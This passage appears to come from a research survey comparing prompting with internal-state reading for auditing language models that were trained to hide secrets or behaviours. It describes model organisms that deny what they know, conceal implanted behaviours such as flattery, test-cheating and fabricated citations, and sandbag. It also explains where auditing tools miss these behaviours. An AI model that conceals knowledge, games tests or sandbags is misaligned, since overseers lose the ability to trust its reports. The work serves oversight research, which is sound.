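Comparing two models on the same text is more open-ended, because it largely cancels out what the text contributes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that activation differences on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject a model was fine-tuned on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on such differences and found that a reader trained for one model also works on lightly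 fine-tuned copies. But these methods describe what fine-tuning changed, not everything the model knew before.

Nobody seems to have used verbal readings to describe everything a model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that other language models could search, group and summarise large numbers of readings. Someone would still have to choose texts that bring out the knowledge, discard whatever a reader could have got from the text or already knew, and check the remaining claims. The description would probably still miss any facts the model knows that none of the chosen texts bring out.

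## Which finds concealed knowledge better, prompting or reading internal states?

A model may also fail to state something because its training taught it not to. The gaps between knowing and saying that *Inside-Out* measured were unintended, but developers can also train a model to use a fact while denying that it knows it. Asking such a model directly is a poor test. In most comparisons so far, well-organised prompting has uncovered more secrets than reading internal states has. Researchers disagree about how much these comparisons show about secrets that developers did not deliberately train into a model.

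### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one side fine-tunes a model to use a particular fact or behave in a particular way, and to deny it when asked. The other side, the auditor, tries to find the secret. Because the first side chose the secret, the researchers can check the auditor's answer. To compare tools, they give the auditor one tool at a time and measure how much more often it succeeds than with no tool.

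Some early auditors were teams of people, but people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. The auditor is now usually a language model, which can start afresh every time. Researchers call the model with the secret a model organism.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep secrets.

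| Secret | What the model does | What the auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word but never says it | The word, in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that suits a man or a woman but denies knowing which | Male or female, in one guess |

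On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had it in their prompts, so they had clearly learned it. The auditors were smaller than the models they examined, because the auditors of future leading models may also be weaker than the models they audit.

The researchers read internal states in several ways, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens computes probabilities for the next token from a vector *h* at an earlier layer instead of the last one:

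$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the model's own matrix that scores every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "gold" is probable in a middle layer but not in the output, the model may have represented the word and then suppressed it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from many thousands:

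$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f v_f$$

The vector *b* is fixed, *v<sub>f</sub>* is the direction for feature *f*, and *a<sub>f</sub>* is its strength, which is zero for most features. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, so a person or another model can label them. Cywiński and colleagues chose which features to show the auditor by the score

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \log\frac{1}{r_f}$$

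where *ā<sub>f</sub>* is the feature's average strength on the chosen tokens and *r<sub>f</sub>* is how often it is active in text generally. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 5 that is active half the time scores about 3.5. A feature of strength 2 that is active 1% of the time scores about 9.2, so the auditor would see that one first.

Both methods raised the auditor's success rate in most cases when the models were answering ordinary requests. Readings from the models before their secret training did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control makes it unlikely that the auditor was relying only on general knowledge.

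The second set of prompts asked for the secret directly, and the models mostly refused. The best prompting methods had a model continue a text that someone else had begun, instead of answering in its usual role. They found the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also beat an auditor that saw only the question and the answer, but they did worse than the best prompting methods. Nearly every method failed to find the secret word.

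Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker internal signals to the fact that a model can refuse a question without using the secret. The secret is stored in the parameters, but the internal states for that answer may not contain it. An auditor who reads internal states therefore still needs a prompt that makes the model use the secret.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used only answers that concealed the behaviour, while the stronger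 one also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model under study and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten predictions, and a model judge counted the attempt as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each tool was used in 16 attempts on each model, or 896 attempts in total.

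| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three special prompting techniques | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers after pushing internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting techniques did not help until a second model organised the questioning. On its own, the auditor left one technique unused in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. When it did use a technique, it often chose an opening that the model being audited would probably have produced anyway. The second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results, so the auditor no longer had to think of good questions one by one.

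The five white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, Activation Oracles (which answer questions about internal states) and two methods that change the model's internal states as it writes. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The last column compares the tools' average success rate with that of ordinary conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
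|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some of the tools raised success by more than the gain in the first row, from 40.2% to 46.9%. Pushing these models towards honesty lowered success by about 11 points, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%, still well below the best prompting tool, which found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on the same models.

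One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In a model trained on documents, the auditor found it in one of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about regulation and criticism of government. The auditor found it in 14 attempts with Activation Oracles and in 15 with each of two of the organised prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with this model, but the auditor found the bias in nearly every attempt with one of the prompting tools.

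### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide good evidence without making the auditor more successful. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming competitions, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools distracted the auditor. For example, after reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them.

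The success rates therefore depend on the auditor as well as the tools, and a more capable auditor might make better use of internal states. The comparison was also uneven, because the organised prompting tools could generate new prompts in response to a hint from the auditor, whereas the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the Activation Oracles read the internal states for 50 fixed, general prompts. If none of those prompts made the model use its secret, the internal states may have contained little evidence of it. A fairer comparison would give the white-box tools prompts generated in the same way.

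The highest success rate, 58.0%, is also an average of very different results. The tool that achieved it has the model continue plain text, which closely resembles training on documents, and it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Since all four groups were the same size, its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%.

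Prompting can fail to reveal a secret that is narrow enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits detected a model's hidden loyalty only when the auditor already knew whom it favoured, and then only sometimes.

### Asking a model how its parameters changed

If a model's secret appears only after a certain phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase could question the model for a long time without seeing the secret. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, then trained them to describe how fine-tuning had changed them.

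Each of their 4,760 fine-tuned models had a favourite topic, such as basketball, and mentioned it only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. The researchers used 4,660 of these models to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they could add to any of them. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is a fine-tuned model, *q<sub>i</sub>* a question about its training and *y<sub>i</sub>* the right answer, the training looks for the adapter *A* that minimises

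$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i+A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

The training rewarded an adapter for making every model name the topic it had learned. The researchers then added the adapter to the remaining 100 models and asked each one what its topic was.

A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, while asking the same question without it scored 1.21. Asking 20 random questions and having another model guess the topic from the replies scored 1.38. An auditor who knew the form of the code and tried a different one with each question would still cover only 20 of 1,000 possibilities. When the researchers put the right code in front of all 20 questions, prompting did about as well as the adapter. But the adapter didn't need the code, and it still worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

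It could not recover the code itself. A version trained to name the three digits failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models. Adapters were also very specialised. An adapter trained on favourite topics scored 1.25 at naming the news headline a model had learned about, while one trained for that task scored 4.22.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a larger model and a much wider range of implanted behaviours. On AuditBench, an auditor with their adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best prompting tool, which reduces the lead over prompting to about one point. That difference means very little with only 14 behaviours in the test.

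The adapter did provide a signal in an earlier auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests. Ten detection methods, including prompting and probes, had failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. With the adapter, these models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag, so a single such answer would be weak evidence of sandbagging.

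False reports are a more serious problem for a global explanation. When Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter to the original model, the model described many behaviours that it didn't have and that came from the adapter's training examples. The adapter was also worse at finding what a model had learned before the adapter was trained, which is most of what a model knows. Two hidden behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers implanted them after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the model had them before.

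These adapters fit neither method neatly, because the auditor asks a question and reads an answer, as in prompting, but must first be able to change the model's parameters and train hundreds of examples.

### Are implanted secrets too easy to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that training on one narrow subject may leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models that had learned, for example, false facts about baking or a hidden word. An auditor that could compare their internal states with those of the original models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. The best auditor using only prompts did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

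The authors interpret this apparently clear win for internal states as a warning about the test, because they suspect that the models overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can do slightly better by representing baking all the time, even while processing unrelated text. Adding ordinary text to the training data mostly removed the traces, and broad training for conversation left few or none.

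The secret-word experiment had the same problem. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the model without unrelated conversations, and the white-box methods worked unrealistically well. After they added ten times as much unrelated material as secret material, nearly every method failed when they asked for the secret directly.

More realistic training doesn't always make a secret harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to implant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They made 61 models and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the habit would then be due mainly to how the model had learned it.

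Activation Oracles led the auditor to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained new models on the written answers of these 61 models, which passed on the habits without the original training data. For the new models, the average was only 16.3%. Building the habit into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental habit might arise, also tended to make it harder for the tools to find. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on Activation Oracles. In eight comparisons, it lowered their accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

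The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues excluded models whose habits were easy to spot in ordinary answers from the main results. Their study can't settle whether prompting or reading internal states works better. But it shows that an auditing game with one training method is poor evidence about a white-box tool, because another method could produce the same behaviour and give the tool a very different score. The tools also did best when they could compare a model with its original version, and many leading models have no suitable version for comparison.

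Implanted secrets can also be unrealistically hard to uncover by questioning. AuditBench's models were trained to resist the kinds of questions an auditor would ask, but a model that acquires a secret by accident may not resist them.

### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

Some models already conceal facts when they are released. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid certain political subjects or misstate facts about them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this censorship to test auditing methods in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers. They then asked a censored model each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

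One of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts when asked directly and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. Several prompting methods also revealed more than direct questions did, both on this model and on much larger ones such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced.

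Sparse autoencoders showed no clear benefit. A few features seemed to add information, but most reflected words already in the text. Probes did better at recognising false answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, they were nearly as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it, but for the larger Qwen3-32B they were less accurate. Asking the model in this way was almost as good as using an uncensored model as the judge.

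This supports the case for prompting, with two reservations. First, the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, and facts that a model sometimes states are probably easier to recover than facts it never states. Second, the results for particular prompting methods on implanted secrets did not carry over. One method had found the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but it made both Qwen models less honest than an ordinary question did. No method in the study removed all the false answers.

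### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues also avoided implanted behaviours, by studying ordinary ones. Nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour, so the team tested whether reading internal states helped to predict the effect of editing the prompt, and found that it did not.

Each prediction is the estimated probability that a given edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by 15 or less. The researchers leave out the cases in between.

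Sparse autoencoders did no better in this test than Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders. The researchers tried different numbers of readings for 1,294 statements about Gemma. Compared with using the conversation alone, the AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The readings improved some predictions, but misleading readings cancelled out the gains.

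Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools do better in auditing games because an implanted secret looks out of place. If "gold" appears in a reading but not in the conversation, the auditor has an obvious lead. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already visible in the prompt. The difficult part is working out which of the many visible features matters, and the readings seldom show this.

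These tools might be most useful for suggesting causes nobody had considered. The researchers tested this with four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped explain a model's behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a short description of each behaviour, without any readings. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The four cases therefore don't show that the readings were necessary, though the sample is small and the causes may have been unusually easy to guess.

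The test only partly answers the objection about auditing games. It uses natural behaviour, but the models weren't hiding anything, so a tool could fail the test and still be good at finding secrets. The test also excludes tools that change internal states, because these could come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. And anyone who can question the model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a prediction in practice. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a substitute for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. Researchers have less reason to rely on a tool for those questions if it doesn't help with predictions they can check.
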